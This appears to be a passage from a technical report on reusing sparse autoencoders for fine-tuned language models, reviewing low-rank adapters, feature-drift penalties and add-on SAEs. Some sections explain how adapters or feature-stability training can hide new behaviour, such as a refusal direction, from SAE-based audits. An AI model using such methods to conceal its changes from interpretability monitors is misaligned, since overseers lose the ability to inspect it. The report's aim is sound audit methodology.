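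Training only a few parameters doesn't guarantee little forgetting. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes an experiment on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, in which LoRA came close to full fine-tuning in accuracy but added strong new directions to the weights, and these caused forgetting. The same could happen with an adapter on an SAE, so replay of old text is worth keeping even when only the adapter is trained.

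### Cheap changes that are not low-rank

A shift in the mean needs only new biases. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $m$ to every activation, the exact correction is

$$b_{\text{dec}}' = b_{\text{dec}} + m, \qquad b_{\text{enc}}' = b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\, m.$$

This follows from the same formulas, where an offset changes only the biases, as Chen and colleagues note. In the three-dimensional example, if $(0, 0, 3)$ is added to every activation, the SAE needs a decoder bias of $(0, 0, 3)$ and an encoder bias of $-3$ for the third feature. Finding these biases requires no training, because the offset $m$ is the average difference between the two models' activations on the same text.

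Adjusting the encoder weights for a change in activation scale can take a full-rank update. If fine-tuning shrinks every activation by 15%, the update that corrects for this is a multiple of $W_{\text{enc}}$, with rank 2,304. A rank-16 adapter can't represent that update, but dividing the input by 0.85 corrects the scale with a single number.

*HyperAdapt* (2025) uses the same fact to fine-tune language models. It scales the rows and columns of a frozen matrix, which takes only $n + m$ trainable parameters for an $n \times m$ matrix and can still produce a high-rank update. For an SAE's encoder, this would mean one gain per feature and one per activation dimension, or 67,840 parameters in total, as many as a rank-one adapter. Galichin and colleagues' account of feature drift makes it likely that thousands of features have individually become stronger or weaker. Gains could correct these changes,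 but they can't give a feature an arbitrary new direction.

It therefore makes sense to correct the mean first, then the scale and perhaps the individual gains, and leave the rest to the low-rank update. Otherwise, the adapter's few components may go toward correcting errors that simpler parameters could fix. No SAE experiments seem to combine these steps.

### What an adapter saves

An SAE with 65,536 features on activations of width 2,304 has $2 \times 65{,}536 \times 2{,}304$, or 302 million, weights in its two matrices. A rank-16 adapter on both has $2 \times 16 \times (65{,}536 + 2{,}304)$, or 2.17 million, which is 0.7% as many. Gemma 2 2B has this width and 26 layers. With 32-bit numbers and without the biases, the costs compare as follows:

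| | All SAE weights | Rank-16 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable weights | 302 million | 2.17 million |
| Memory for gradients and Adam's two running averages | 3.6 GB | 26 MB |
| Storage for one SAE and one fine-tune | 1.2 GB | 8.7 MB |
| Storage for 26 layers and 100 fine-tunes | 3.1 TB | 23 GB, plus 31 GB for the base SAEs |

The memory saving hardly matters for one SAE of this size on a modern accelerator, but it helps when training many SAEs together or using a much wider dictionary. The storage saving is larger in practice. It would make it practical to keep an SAE for every model in a library of LoRA fine-tunes, which would be too expensive with full copies.

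Collecting the activations takes the same compute whether we train a low-rank adapter or update all the SAE's weights, and it is a large part of the total. Running Gemma 2 2B up to its middle layer takes roughly 2 billion arithmetic operations per token. Training the full SAE with ordinary dense matrix products takes about 1.5 billion more. Using an adapter freezes the SAE's matrices, which removes about 0.6 billion of those operations because the matrices no longer need gradients. The total falls from about 3.5 to 2.9 billion operations, or 17%. The percentage is smaller if the model has to write the training text first.

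An adapter would save more if it needed fewer tokens than full fine-tuning. This is plausible for a correction that all features share, because every token provides evidence about the same few directions, but less so for rare features, whose coefficients still depend on the few tokens that activate them. Testing either case requires comparing the two methods at several token counts, and that comparison is missing.

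### Rank-2 adapters on an unchanged model

The closest experiment is Karvonen's, on SAEs for the original Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. He wanted to reduce the loss gap of finished SAEs. Ordinary training minimises squared error on stored activations and takes no account of what the model does with the reconstruction. He therefore added a short second stage with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{KL}},$$

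where KL is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE spliced in. Recomputing $\alpha$ for every batch gives the two terms equal size, so the total stays on the scale of the original reconstruction loss and the old learning rate and sparsity penalty remain usable. The raw ratio between the terms varied from 50 to 1,000 across models and layers.

This stage used 25 million tokens, whereas training typically uses 250 million to 5 billion, and it cut the loss gap by 20% to 50%. For Gemma SAEs with 40, 80 or 160 active features per token, it matched or beat training with the combined loss from the start, in about half the time. With 20 active features, it did worse and had not finished converging.

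Karvonen compared full fine-tuning of an SAE with LoRA adapters of rank 2 and rank 64 placed directly on its weights. The SAE was a TopK model with about 65,000 features, 80 of them active per token, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Full fine-tuning was consistently better than either adapter, but rank 2 achieved more than half of its gain. If both the encoder and decoder matrices have an adapter, rank 2 uses about 271,000 parameters, or 0.09% of the SAE's total, and rank 64 uses 32 times as many.

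Another of Karvonen's experiments suggests what kind of error the small adapter fixed. He left the SAE unchanged and passed its output through a low-rank map, $y = \hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$, which gave about 60% of the gain from full fine-tuning. The map folds into the decoder and its bias and does not affect the encoder, so it achieved this without changing which features were active or how strongly. It corrected the output in a few shared directions, which a low-rank update does well. When he added the map to an SAE he had already fine-tuned, it brought almost no further improvement, so both methods seem to remove the same error.

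Full fine-tuning also changed the decoder more than the encoder in all of his SAEs except a ReLU SAE with about 16,000 features. This is a modest reason to give the decoder more of the adapter's rank, at least when the goal is to reduce the loss gap.

Lowering the loss gap did not reliably improve the features. Karvonen ran SAEBench on SAEs whose weights he had fully fine-tuned for 15 million tokens. ReLU SAEs improved on RAVEL and on sparse probing, which tests whether single features track known concepts, but got worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier by ablating features. TopK SAEs changed less, improving at removing spurious correlations and getting worse on RAVEL and unlearning. He doesn't report these tests for the adapters, so we don't know whether a low-rank update damages the features less or more than full fine-tuning.

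The improvement from such a small update is encouraging, but the model stayed the same throughout the experiment. The dictionary therefore never had to represent changed activations, let alone new directions.

Karvonen's result also makes adapters harder to evaluate on a fine-tuned model, because an adapter may lower the loss gap without learning anything specific to the fine-tuning. In the swap by Kissane and colleagues, the base SAE had a loss gap of 0.10 nats on Mistral's chat version, and the chat SAE had a gap of 0.08. If Karvonen's recipe cut the base SAE's gap by its usual 20% to 50%, it would fall to between 0.05 and 0.08 nats, equal to or below the chat SAE's. A fair comparison has to give the retrained SAE the same extra training stage. Training a matching adapter for the base model would show how much of the gain is unrelated to fine-tuning.

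The combined loss also increases the compute needed to generate activations. The whole model has to run twice on every batch, with a backward pass, and several SAEs can't share the results. For six SAEs at a middle layer, Karvonen estimates that this step takes up to 48 times as much compute. Plain squared error was enough for the 5-million-token repair on Mistral, so a first attempt at adaptation can leave out the KL term.

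His ordering, with a low rank close behind full training, also appears in language models. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B in both further pretraining and instruction tuning, and that rank 256 closed the gap only in instruction tuning. It also reports that early studies claiming parameter-efficient adapters equal full fine-tuning used the same dataset to choose the best checkpoint and to report its score. With separate data and 10 to 20 random seeds, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. Differences between adapted SAEs may be just as small, so one run of each method would be weak evidence of which is better.

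### Does a LoRA fine-tune need only a low-rank correction?

If the model's weights changed by a low-rank update, a low-rank update to the SAE's weights is enough in one special case. Suppose a developer adds a rank-$r$ adapter to a single matrix that writes directly into the residual stream, and the SAE reads the stream right after that write. Every change to the activation then lies in the $r$ directions that the adapter can write to. A rank-$r$ decoder update can cover those directions. A rank-$r$ encoder update can at least stop the old features from reacting to them, although it may also have to discard some of what the base model represented there.

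Even one transformer layer can break this pattern. LoRA often modifies attention's query and key matrices, which determine how much each token draws from earlier ones. A small change to these matrices makes attention copy different information, and the result can point in any direction that the attention layer can write.

Later layers spread the change further because they are nonlinear. Suppose an early adapter adds $t$ times a fixed direction, and a frozen later layer outputs $(\text{ReLU}(t - 1),\, \text{ReLU}(t - 2))$. For $t = 1.5$ the output is $(0.5, 0)$, and for $t = 3$ it is $(2, 1)$. Changes along one direction have become changes that span two, and a real layer has thousands of such units.

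The adapters in later layers add their own directions. In Gemma 2 9B, with a rank-4 adapter on every attention output matrix, those adapters alone can add up to about 150 directions by layer 38. At rank 32, they can add up to about 1,200, out of the model's 3,584 dimensions. The actual totals may be lower because the updates may overlap, but the low rank of each adapter doesn't guarantee that the total change is low-rank.

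We have to measure how many directions fine-tuning uses in practice. Chopra's four fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B updated every weight, yet a single direction dominated the activation change at layer 7, so full fine-tuning doesn't rule out a low-rank correction in early layers. At layer 22, no direction accounted for more than a third of the variance in the activation change. Chopra subtracts the mean change before this calculation, so both results describe the part of the change that new biases could not fix.

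The late-layer result makes rank 1 or 2 look inadequate, but rank 16 or 64 might still be enough. If the leading direction explains 17% of the variance, the next fifteen could explain most of the rest, or the rest could be spread over hundreds of directions. Chopra computed up to 50 directions per layer but reports only the share of the largest. The shares of all the directions would be more useful for choosing a rank, and anyone with activations from both models can compute them before training an adapter.

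### A claim that LoRA features lie outside the dictionary

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026), a preprint on Gemma-2-9B, seems to give a much more pessimistic answer. Prasanth K trained LoRA adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 10,000 Alpaca instructions, then studied the difference between the adapted and the base model's activations at six layers. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the base model reconstructed these differences with a relative error between 1.13 and 2.46, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. New SAEs trained on the differences had errors from 0.34 to 0.65, and their features were not very similar to Gemma Scope's. Prasanth K concludes that LoRA uses directions that the base dictionary doesn't capture, and that audits with base SAEs may miss what an adapter does.

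If that were right, an SAE-side adapter would have to build many new directions, and a low rank would be a poor choice. But the main test doesn't measure how well a base SAE works on a fine-tuned model, because it gives the SAE only the difference between two activations, while in use the SAE receives a whole activation. An SAE has biases and thresholds, so subtracting its outputs for two activations doesn't give the same result as running it on their difference. For example, if an SAE's decoder bias is $(10, 0)$, it adds that bias to every output, and a small difference such as $(0, 1)$ comes back with a relative error of about 10 even if the SAE reconstructs both full activations perfectly. The informative test is to run the SAE on the adapted model's full activations and compare its error with its error on the base model.

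The same problem affects the preprint's finding that over 93% of the features active on the difference vector were inactive on the base activation. The features the SAE assigns to that vector are not the features that fine-tuning switched on.

The geometric evidence also looks different when compared with the right random baseline. For each feature of the new SAEs, Prasanth K found the most similar of Gemma Scope's 16,384 directions. The average similarity was about 0.071, which he compares with an expected value near zero for random vectors. But zero is the average for a single random pair, while the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions averages about 0.066. The preprint's own medians are between 0.065 and 0.068. He also found a mean angle of about 74° between two 256-dimensional subspaces, with no angle below 20°. Random subspaces of that size would have a mean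 angle of about 77° and none below about 59°.

So the new features match the old dictionary about as well as random directions would. They may be foreign to the old dictionary, or they may never have learned anything. Each new SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on about a million vectors, with between 10 and 42 features active on a typical token. If most of the others were dead, their decoder directions would still be close to their random starting values. Prasanth K doesn't report how many features were alive, but does acknowledge that the study lacks a comparison between two SAEs trained separately on the base model, which could show whether 0.071 is unusual.

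His adapters are also a weak test of learned behaviour, because the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts. He names this as the study's main limitation. He used one dataset and one random seed.

The comparison across layers is still useful. The new SAEs needed 10 to 12 active features per token at layer 5 and 30 to 42 at layer 38, and their errors rose from about 0.35 to between 0.61 and 0.65. A rank-4 adapter produced a more complicated difference at layer 38 than a rank-32 adapter did at layer 5. This fits the argument that depth matters more than the rank of the model's own LoRA update, and agrees with Chopra's results on fully fine-tuned models.

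The agreement is only suggestive. Prasanth K chose one sparsity penalty at layer 5 and used it everywhere, which could change the number of active features in deeper layers. He also didn't subtract the average difference, so some of what the SAEs reconstructed may be a constant shift. He takes the fact that the difference varies in every coordinate as a sign that it isn't low-dimensional, but a change along the single direction $(1, 1, 1)$ also varies in every coordinate.

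This doesn't make base SAEs safe for auditing LoRA fine-tunes. In LoRA-adapted CLIP, for example, the base SAE became unreliable on unfamiliar images. But the preprint gives no good reason to rule out a low-rank correction to the SAE.

### Reading the rank from a fully fine-tuned SAE

A more direct way to find the rank is to fine-tune all of a base SAE's weights once and look at what changed. The singular value decomposition splits the change in each matrix into separate components, ordered by strength:

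$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad \text{share}(r) = \frac{\sum_{k \le r} \sigma_k^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

Each component has rank one, and the sum of the first $r$ is as close to $\Delta W$ as a rank-$r$ matrix can get. If 16 components account for 95% of the squared change, a rank-16 adapter could in principle have made nearly the same update. This test only works for an SAE whose training started from the base SAE's weights, because its features keep their positions. An SAE retrained from scratch learns its features in a different order, so subtracting the base SAE's weights from its weights is meaningless.

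*Behemoth* (2026) applied this test to small language models trained on synthetic facts, with matrices of rank up to 256. After full fine-tuning to change one fact, fewer than 40 components typically held 95% of the change, especially in the MLP layers. The LoRA results were roughly consistent with this, since adapting one block was enough to change the fact at rank 64 or more, while rank 32 generally required adapting several.

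Counting every nonzero singular value gives a very different and misleading answer. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) compared two instruction-tuned models, gemma-2b-it and mistral-7b-it, with their base versions. The changes to all MLP, key and value matrices had full rank, and most of the others were nearly full-rank. But gradient noise and rounding are enough to make a matrix full-rank, even when a few components contain nearly everything of interest. In the same paper, Gemma 2B classified film reviews almost as accurately with rank-8 LoRA as with full fine-tuning (96.5% against 96.9%), though that task is much easier than following instructions.

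The paper also found that training a random selection of individual weights worked about as well as LoRA with the same number of parameters. This suggests training a random selection of SAE weights as another baseline. If this did as well as a low-rank adapter, the small number of parameters would explain the result, and there would be no need to assume that the correction has low rank.

Noise from rare features is a particular problem for SAEs because Adam can move a rarely active feature by a tenth of its length in one batch, and thousands of such moves in unrelated directions look like a high-rank change. Fine-tuning the base SAE on the base model's activations for the same number of steps would show how much of the weight change's spectrum comes from continued training alone.

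The raw singular values also weight all directions equally. A better method is to decompose the effect of the weight changes on real text. For the encoder, this means computing the singular values of $\Delta W_{\text{enc}}\, C^{1/2}$, where $C = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$ is the average outer product of the activations. For the decoder, it means computing the principal components of the vectors $\Delta W_{\text{dec}} f(x)$. A large weight change on a feature that rarely activates then contributes little to the average, so rare features that matter for safety need a separate check.

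The most convincing version of this test keeps only the top $r$ components of the weight update, adds them to the base SAE and splices the result into the fine-tuned model. Repeating this for several values of $r$ shows how quickly the loss gap and FVU approach those of the fully fine-tuned SAE. Good results at a low rank would show that a suitable adapter exists, and people could store the compressed update even if they trained all the weights to get it. Bad results would be less conclusive, since an adapter trained at low rank from the start might find a better solution than the truncated update.

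Nobody appears to have published this test for an SAE, but much of the material for it already exists. McDougall and colleagues made the instruction-tuned SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 by fine-tuning the pretrained models' SAEs. If the released files keep the features in the same order, anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other and compute the spectrum of the difference across layers and model sizes, without training anything. A low effective rank would be strong evidence for adapters, but a high one would be harder to interpret because the fine-tuning also switched to conversational text and may have run for hundreds of millions of tokens.

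## Can the model be fitted to the SAE instead?

The low-rank adapter can also be added to the language model while the SAE stays frozen. This closes 30% to 55% of the loss gap when the SAE was trained on that same model. Nobody appears to have tested whether it helps a base SAE describe a fine-tuned model, and in that case the adapter could hide features missing from the SAE's dictionary.

### How a model-side adapter works

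Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, insert a frozen SAE after one layer and add LoRA matrices to the attention and MLP weights of other layers. They train only these matrices, $\Theta$, to minimise

$$\text{KL}\left(p_{\text{SAE},\,\Theta},\; p_{\text{original}}\right),$$

the divergence between the adapted model's next-token predictions with the SAE spliced in and the original model's predictions without it. The original model supplies the targets, so any text will do.

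The type of SAE determines which layers can have adapters. In a JumpReLU SAE, the number of active features depends on the incoming activation. An adapter in a layer before the SAE could reduce the loss by making more features active, so Chen and colleagues adapt only the layers after the SAE. A TopK SAE always keeps $k$ features active, so every layer can have an adapter.

With adapters only after the SAE, every feature has exactly the same activations as in the original model, and only how the later layers respond to them changes. Adapters before the SAE can also change which features are active.

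### The gains when SAE and model belong together

Most tests use Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. After training on 15 million tokens from the Pile, the remaining loss gaps were between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. Higher-rank adapters did better, and training had not converged.

The correction seems to be simple, since adapting only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the reduction from adapting all later layers. Changing the model may also be unnecessary, because Karvonen's short fine-tuning of the SAE itself cut the gap by a similar 20% to 50%. The adapters improved the loss on average but made it worse on 37% of tokens.

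Chen and colleagues also compared their method with end-to-end SAEs, which learn from the start to preserve the model's predictions instead of reconstructing its activations. This requires a backward pass through the language model at every step. The table shows how long each method took to reach a given loss with the SAE spliced in:

| Model | Loss (nats) | TopK SAE with model-side adapters | End-to-end SAE |
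|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.60 | 12 hours | 37 hours |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.57 | 12 hours | 243 hours |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.73 | 9 hours | 96 hours |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.70 | 70 hours | 156 hours |

The adapters were 2 to 20 times faster, depending on the target. On Llama, though, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached 2.67 nats, while the adapted model got no lower than 2.70.

The largest gains came from splicing in several SAEs at once, as researchers do to trace a computation across layers. Each SAE receives activations that the previous ones have distorted, so the errors build up quickly. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28, the adapters lowered the model's total loss (not the loss gap) from 7.83 to 2.78 nats, or from a perplexity of about 2,500 to 16. With three SAEs, the loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, which is lower than the loss with a single SAE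 and no adapters.

Gains on downstream tests are smaller. Chen and colleagues ran SAEBench on one TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with rank-64 adapters in all layers. The accuracy of single-feature classifiers rose from 0.732 to 0.760, and an automated interpretability score stayed about the same (0.832 before, 0.830 after). The best score for removing a spurious correlation rose from 0.448 to 0.526, but nearly all of this gain came from the setting that ablates 100 features. At the other six settings, the scores differed by at most 0.019.

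The steering test used four features, such as one for San Francisco, and measured the increase in the likelihood the model assigned to matching text. The adapters added 0.44 to 2.50 points, on a scale where the original likelihoods span 100 points, and had little effect on unrelated text.

The adapters mostly left general ability intact. With the SAE inserted, they raised Gemma 2 2B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 44.2% to 45.8%, compared with 49.3% for the original model without an SAE. With the SAE removed, the adapted models usually scored about as well as the originals, although the 9B model dropped from 70.0% to 68.8% on MMLU.

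### Why this is not evidence about transfer

As in Karvonen's experiments, each SAE had been trained on the model it was spliced into. If a base SAE lacks directions that fine-tuning introduced, the same training could restore the fine-tuned model's behaviour without adding those directions to the dictionary.

Suppose a chat model responds to a harmful request by writing a refusal direction $r$ at the SAE's layer, and the base SAE has no entry for $r$. The reconstruction loses $r$ but keeps an old feature for harmful content, with the unit direction $h$. An adapter in the next layer can learn the rank-one update

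$$BA = r\,h^\top,$$

which detects $h$ and writes $r$. The model refuses again and the loss gap closes, but the dictionary still has no feature for refusal. Anyone who traced the refusal through the adapted model would find that the harm feature triggers it one layer later. The deployed model had already decided to refuse by then, perhaps for a different reason.

The FVU would show this failure, because adapters after the SAE can't change its reconstruction error. Adapters before the SAE can hide the failure from the FVU too. They could stop the model from writing $r$ at the SAE's layer and let later layers produce the refusal. Both the loss gap and the FVU would then improve because the adapters had removed what fine-tuning added. A fair test on a fine-tuned model should therefore use adapters only after the SAE and report the FVU on the unadapted model alongside the loss gap.

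In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) move SAEs between related models, but for a different purpose. They splice a frozen SAE into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, train model-side adapters with the same KL objective, then remove the SAE and keep the adapters. In their main experiments, this raised the average score on six mathematics and science benchmarks from 41.2% to between 45% and 49%.

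They compared a publicly available SAE for the reasoning model with two others. One was the same SAE fine-tuned on a version of the model with further reinforcement learning, and the other was trained from scratch on that version. The existing SAE led to an average score of 44.99%, the fine-tuned one to 47.28%, and the one trained from scratch to 47.36%. These scores don't establish that fine-tuning an SAE is as good as retraining it, because they measure the model after the SAE has been removed, and they are noisy. Six more correct answers on the two AIME mathematics contests, which have 30 problems each, are enough to explain the fine-tuned SAE's whole advantage over the unchanged one.

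### Do findings carry back to the deployed model?

Even when the adapters work as intended, the researcher is studying a model that nobody deploys. Chen and colleagues accept that this may be unacceptable for some applications, but they argue that splicing in an SAE already alters the model, and that the adapters bring its predictions closer to the original's. In a test on 500,000 tokens, the adapters also moved the activations after the SAE slightly closer to their original values, so they do not seem to have changed the model's computation much.

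This is a good argument for experiments that require splicing. It doesn't apply to someone who only reads features from the running model, since reading them doesn't change the model's computation. Similar predictions can also have different causes, as the refusal example shows. Chen and colleagues have not shown that their method finds more faithful circuits.

To check whether a result from the adapted model also holds in the deployed model, one would have to repeat the intervention there. For a feature $i$, this means subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the real activation and leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place. In the adapted model, one subtracts the corresponding term from the reconstruction. If the same features have the largest effects on a behaviour in both models, the finding probably applies to the deployed one. Training a second adapter from another random seed would be a useful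 control, because a result that changes with the seed comes from the adapter.

### Keeping the dictionary valid during fine-tuning

A developer who controls the fine-tuning can try to keep the SAE from going out of date by penalising changes in its features. Two methods from 2026 apply such a penalty in continual learning, where a model learns several tasks in sequence and tends to forget the earlier ones. They are designed to preserve the model's skills, and an SAE that remains usable would be a side benefit.

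*SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the activations of 200 examples after each task. While the model learns the next task, the method compares the SAE's features on these examples with the stored ones. One loss term penalises changes in the direction of the whole feature vector, and another penalises changes in the strength of each feature that was active.

Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, give each feature a budget within which it can change freely. Let $d_i$ be the average absolute change in feature $i$'s activation. The training loss is

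$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} p_i \max(0,\, d_i - \varepsilon_s)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \max(0,\, \varepsilon_p m_i - d_i)^2,$$

where $F$ is the number of features. The score $m_i$ is high if the new task uses feature $i$ or one with a similar decoder direction, and $p_i$ says how strongly to protect the feature. The first penalty applies when a protected feature changes by more than $\varepsilon_s$. The second applies when a feature relevant to the task changes too little, which prevents the model from protecting old skills by learning nothing.

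The data-free version keeps no old examples. It sets $p_i = 1 - m_i$ and measures changes against the original model on the new task's text. The replay version stores activations from 200 sequences per task and protects every feature on them. It limits the change in each feature's pre-activation, so it also counts changes in features below their thresholds.

Ning and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B's instruction-tuned version with LoRA on the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark, which range from summarising meetings to completing code. The results are averages over three runs:

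| Method | Average final score | Share of each task's score retained |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 69.3% |
| EWC, a penalty on weight changes | 0.524 | 89.6% |
| Feature penalty, data-free | 0.539 | 93.2% |
| Feature penalty, replay | 0.559 | 97.0% |
| SAE-FD | 0.565 | 95.6% |
| O-LoRA, separate low-rank directions for each task | 0.627 | 96.5% |

The penalties greatly reduced forgetting, and the model still learned new tasks about as well as without them. O-LoRA, which doesn't use an SAE, had the best average score here. On ten biomedical tasks, however, the replay version scored much higher than the others, at 0.620 against 0.519 for SAE-FD and 0.509 for O-LoRA. It also took about a third as long per training step as SAE-FD.

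Any such method depends on an SAE that fits the model before fine-tuning starts. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Ning and colleagues found that public SAEs explained only about 57% of the variance on their data. They trained a new one, which explained about 90%.

### Does the penalty preserve meaning?

The SAE's old features could change meaning even as task scores improve, and Ning and colleagues don't test whether they do. They also don't test how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations after training. Their second penalty even pushes the features most relevant to the new task to change, and someone studying the new behaviour would most need to trust the labels of those features.

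Zhang and colleagues report that their frozen SAE still explained over 90% of the variance throughout the eight tasks. It started above 99%, so the unexplained share could have grown tenfold or more. We would also need the same figure for fine-tuning without the penalty before crediting the penalty with keeping the SAE usable. It is also doubtful that the features meant much to begin with, because the SAE has 32,768 of them but was trained on at most 16,000 activations, taken from the last token of up to 2,000 examples from each of eight sources.

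An SAE can still reconstruct a model's activations well after fine-tuning has changed the features a lot. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* tests a simple penalty on the squared distance between the old and new activations. With this penalty, the original SAE's FVU rose only from 0.22 to 0.23 after fine-tuning, but the feature overlap with the original model was only 0.67.

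Features can also stay the same when the activations change. In the toy SAE from the start, with JumpReLU thresholds at 4.5, the activation $(-5, 0)$ turns on only the fourth feature, with a value of 5. If fine-tuning moves the activation to $(-5, -4)$, the fourth feature keeps its value and the others stay off. The data-free penalty registers no change, although the model has started to use a direction that the dictionary lacks.

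The CLIP paper proposes a loss that does detect this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{resid}} = \lVert \Delta x - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta f \rVert_2^2 = \lVert (x' - \hat{x}') - (x - \hat{x}) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the activations before and after fine-tuning. The second form follows from the definition of the reconstruction and shows that the loss penalises any change in the SAE's error vector. In the toy example, the loss equals 16. The paper adds a penalty on features that were inactive in the original model, so that fine-tuning mostly changes the strengths of features already in use. Of these methods, this one is the closest to what is needed to keep using an old dictionary. The paper reports that it matches or exceeds the best existing methods on ImageNet and its distribution-shift tests, but these results are for an image model and measure classification accuracy.

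Ning and colleagues' replay penalty covers the blind spot in another way. When the activation changes by $\Delta x$, a feature's pre-activation changes by $w_i \cdot \Delta x$, where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder row. The 16,384 encoder rows almost certainly span the 3,584-dimensional activation space, so the pre-activations can all stay the same only if the activation does too. The penalty is therefore close to matching the raw activations, with different weighting and some tolerance. Matching in feature space seems to help somewhat. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, average accuracy was 53.50% against 51.31% for raw matching on Vicuna-7B, and 57.13% against 56.80% on Mistral-7B.

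None of these penalties stops later layers from using the same activation differently. They also cover only the text used to compute them, so the same features could drift on other text.

Training a model to keep its features stable also complicates auditing, because it pushes the model to learn new behaviour where the SAE doesn't register it. Low feature drift is then weaker evidence of little change than it would be after ordinary fine-tuning. An SAE or crosscoder that wasn't used in the training would be a better check.

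## Should new features be added instead of changing the old ones?

Adding features is a good choice when fine-tuning introduces only a few new concepts and leaves most of the dictionary valid. The old features keep their weights, so training can't overwrite them, and a few dozen new features need far fewer parameters than a low-rank update that could do the same job. But new features don't correct old ones that now activate in the wrong places. Also, the main experiments with this method used new kinds of text on an unchanged model rather than a fine-tuned one.

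### A second SAE for what the first one misses

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, call their version SAE Boost. They freeze a trained SAE, compute its error on each activation, and train a second, smaller SAE to predict that error:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

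This is the usual SAE loss with a different target. The second SAE takes the whole activation $x$ as input, and the final reconstruction is the sum $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. The second SAE has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing when none of its features are active.

The toy SAE from the start of this report had no feature for the activation $(0, -5)$ and reconstructed it as zero. Adding one feature, with $(0, -1)$ as both its encoder row and its decoder direction, lets the SAE reconstruct it exactly. On the earlier activation $(3.2, 3.9)$, the new feature's score is −3.9, so it stays off and the old reconstruction doesn't change.

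Koriagin and colleagues tested the method at layer 24 of the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each add-on had 1,024 features, with about five active per token. They trained each one on a billion tokens from one of three domains: chemistry, Russian text or United Nations debates. The table shows the explained variance on Qwen, where the original SAE explains 71.9% of the variance on general web text. "Extended SAE" is the original SAE with 1,024 added features, which are the only ones trained.

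| Domain | Original SAE | SAE Boost | Extended SAE | Full fine-tuning | General text after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 44.8% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 74.1% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 85.0% | 51.5% |

Full fine-tuning improved reconstruction the most in every domain, and SAE Boost achieved 52% to 72% of that improvement. But full fine-tuning on domain text alone made the SAE much worse on general text, while a single SAE Boost add-on left it almost unchanged. Koriagin and colleagues also tried shorter fine-tuning runs and mixtures of data, and report that SAE Boost still offered a better trade-off between domain and general text.

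The extended SAE did about as well as SAE Boost, though it used 3 to 9 more active features per token and lost 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points on general text. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding new features while the old ones stay frozen, and less from training the new ones separately on the error.

SAE Boost also improves the model's predictions. With the add-on for Russian, Qwen's cross-entropy fell from 4.72 to 2.06. The paper describes this metric as the change in loss from splicing in the SAE, but its value on ordinary web text is 2.39, which looks much more like the total loss. We can't compute how much the SAE raises the loss without knowing the model's loss with no SAE spliced in.

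Several add-ons can run together. With all three active, explained variance on general text was still between 71.2% and 71.5%. But add-ons trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and the interference became negligible only after about 200 million. That is 40 times as many as the Mistral repair needed, so an add-on doesn't necessarily require less training than a repair.

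### What to check on a fine-tuned model

These experiments used unfamiliar text with the same model the SAE had been trained on. On a fine-tuned model, the SAE's error also includes whatever fine-tuning changed, and the add-on fits the combined error without separating its sources.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear transformation of the input activation can predict a large fraction of an SAE's error vectors, so much of the error may not consist of missing concepts. A feature in the add-on is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning created anything new. A useful control is a second add-on trained on the base model's activations for the same text, because features that appear in both add-ons don't come from fine-tuning. The latent scaling of Minder and colleagues could serve as another check by comparing how strongly each new feature is present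 in the two models.

The add-on can also learn features that only compensate for errors in the old ones. When the toy activation shrinks by 15%, to $(2.72, 3.315)$, the third feature falls below its threshold and turns off. The whole activation then becomes error, and the add-on learns a new feature in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, which duplicates the old one but lacks its label. If an old feature is active where it shouldn't be, the add-on has to learn the opposite direction to cancel it.

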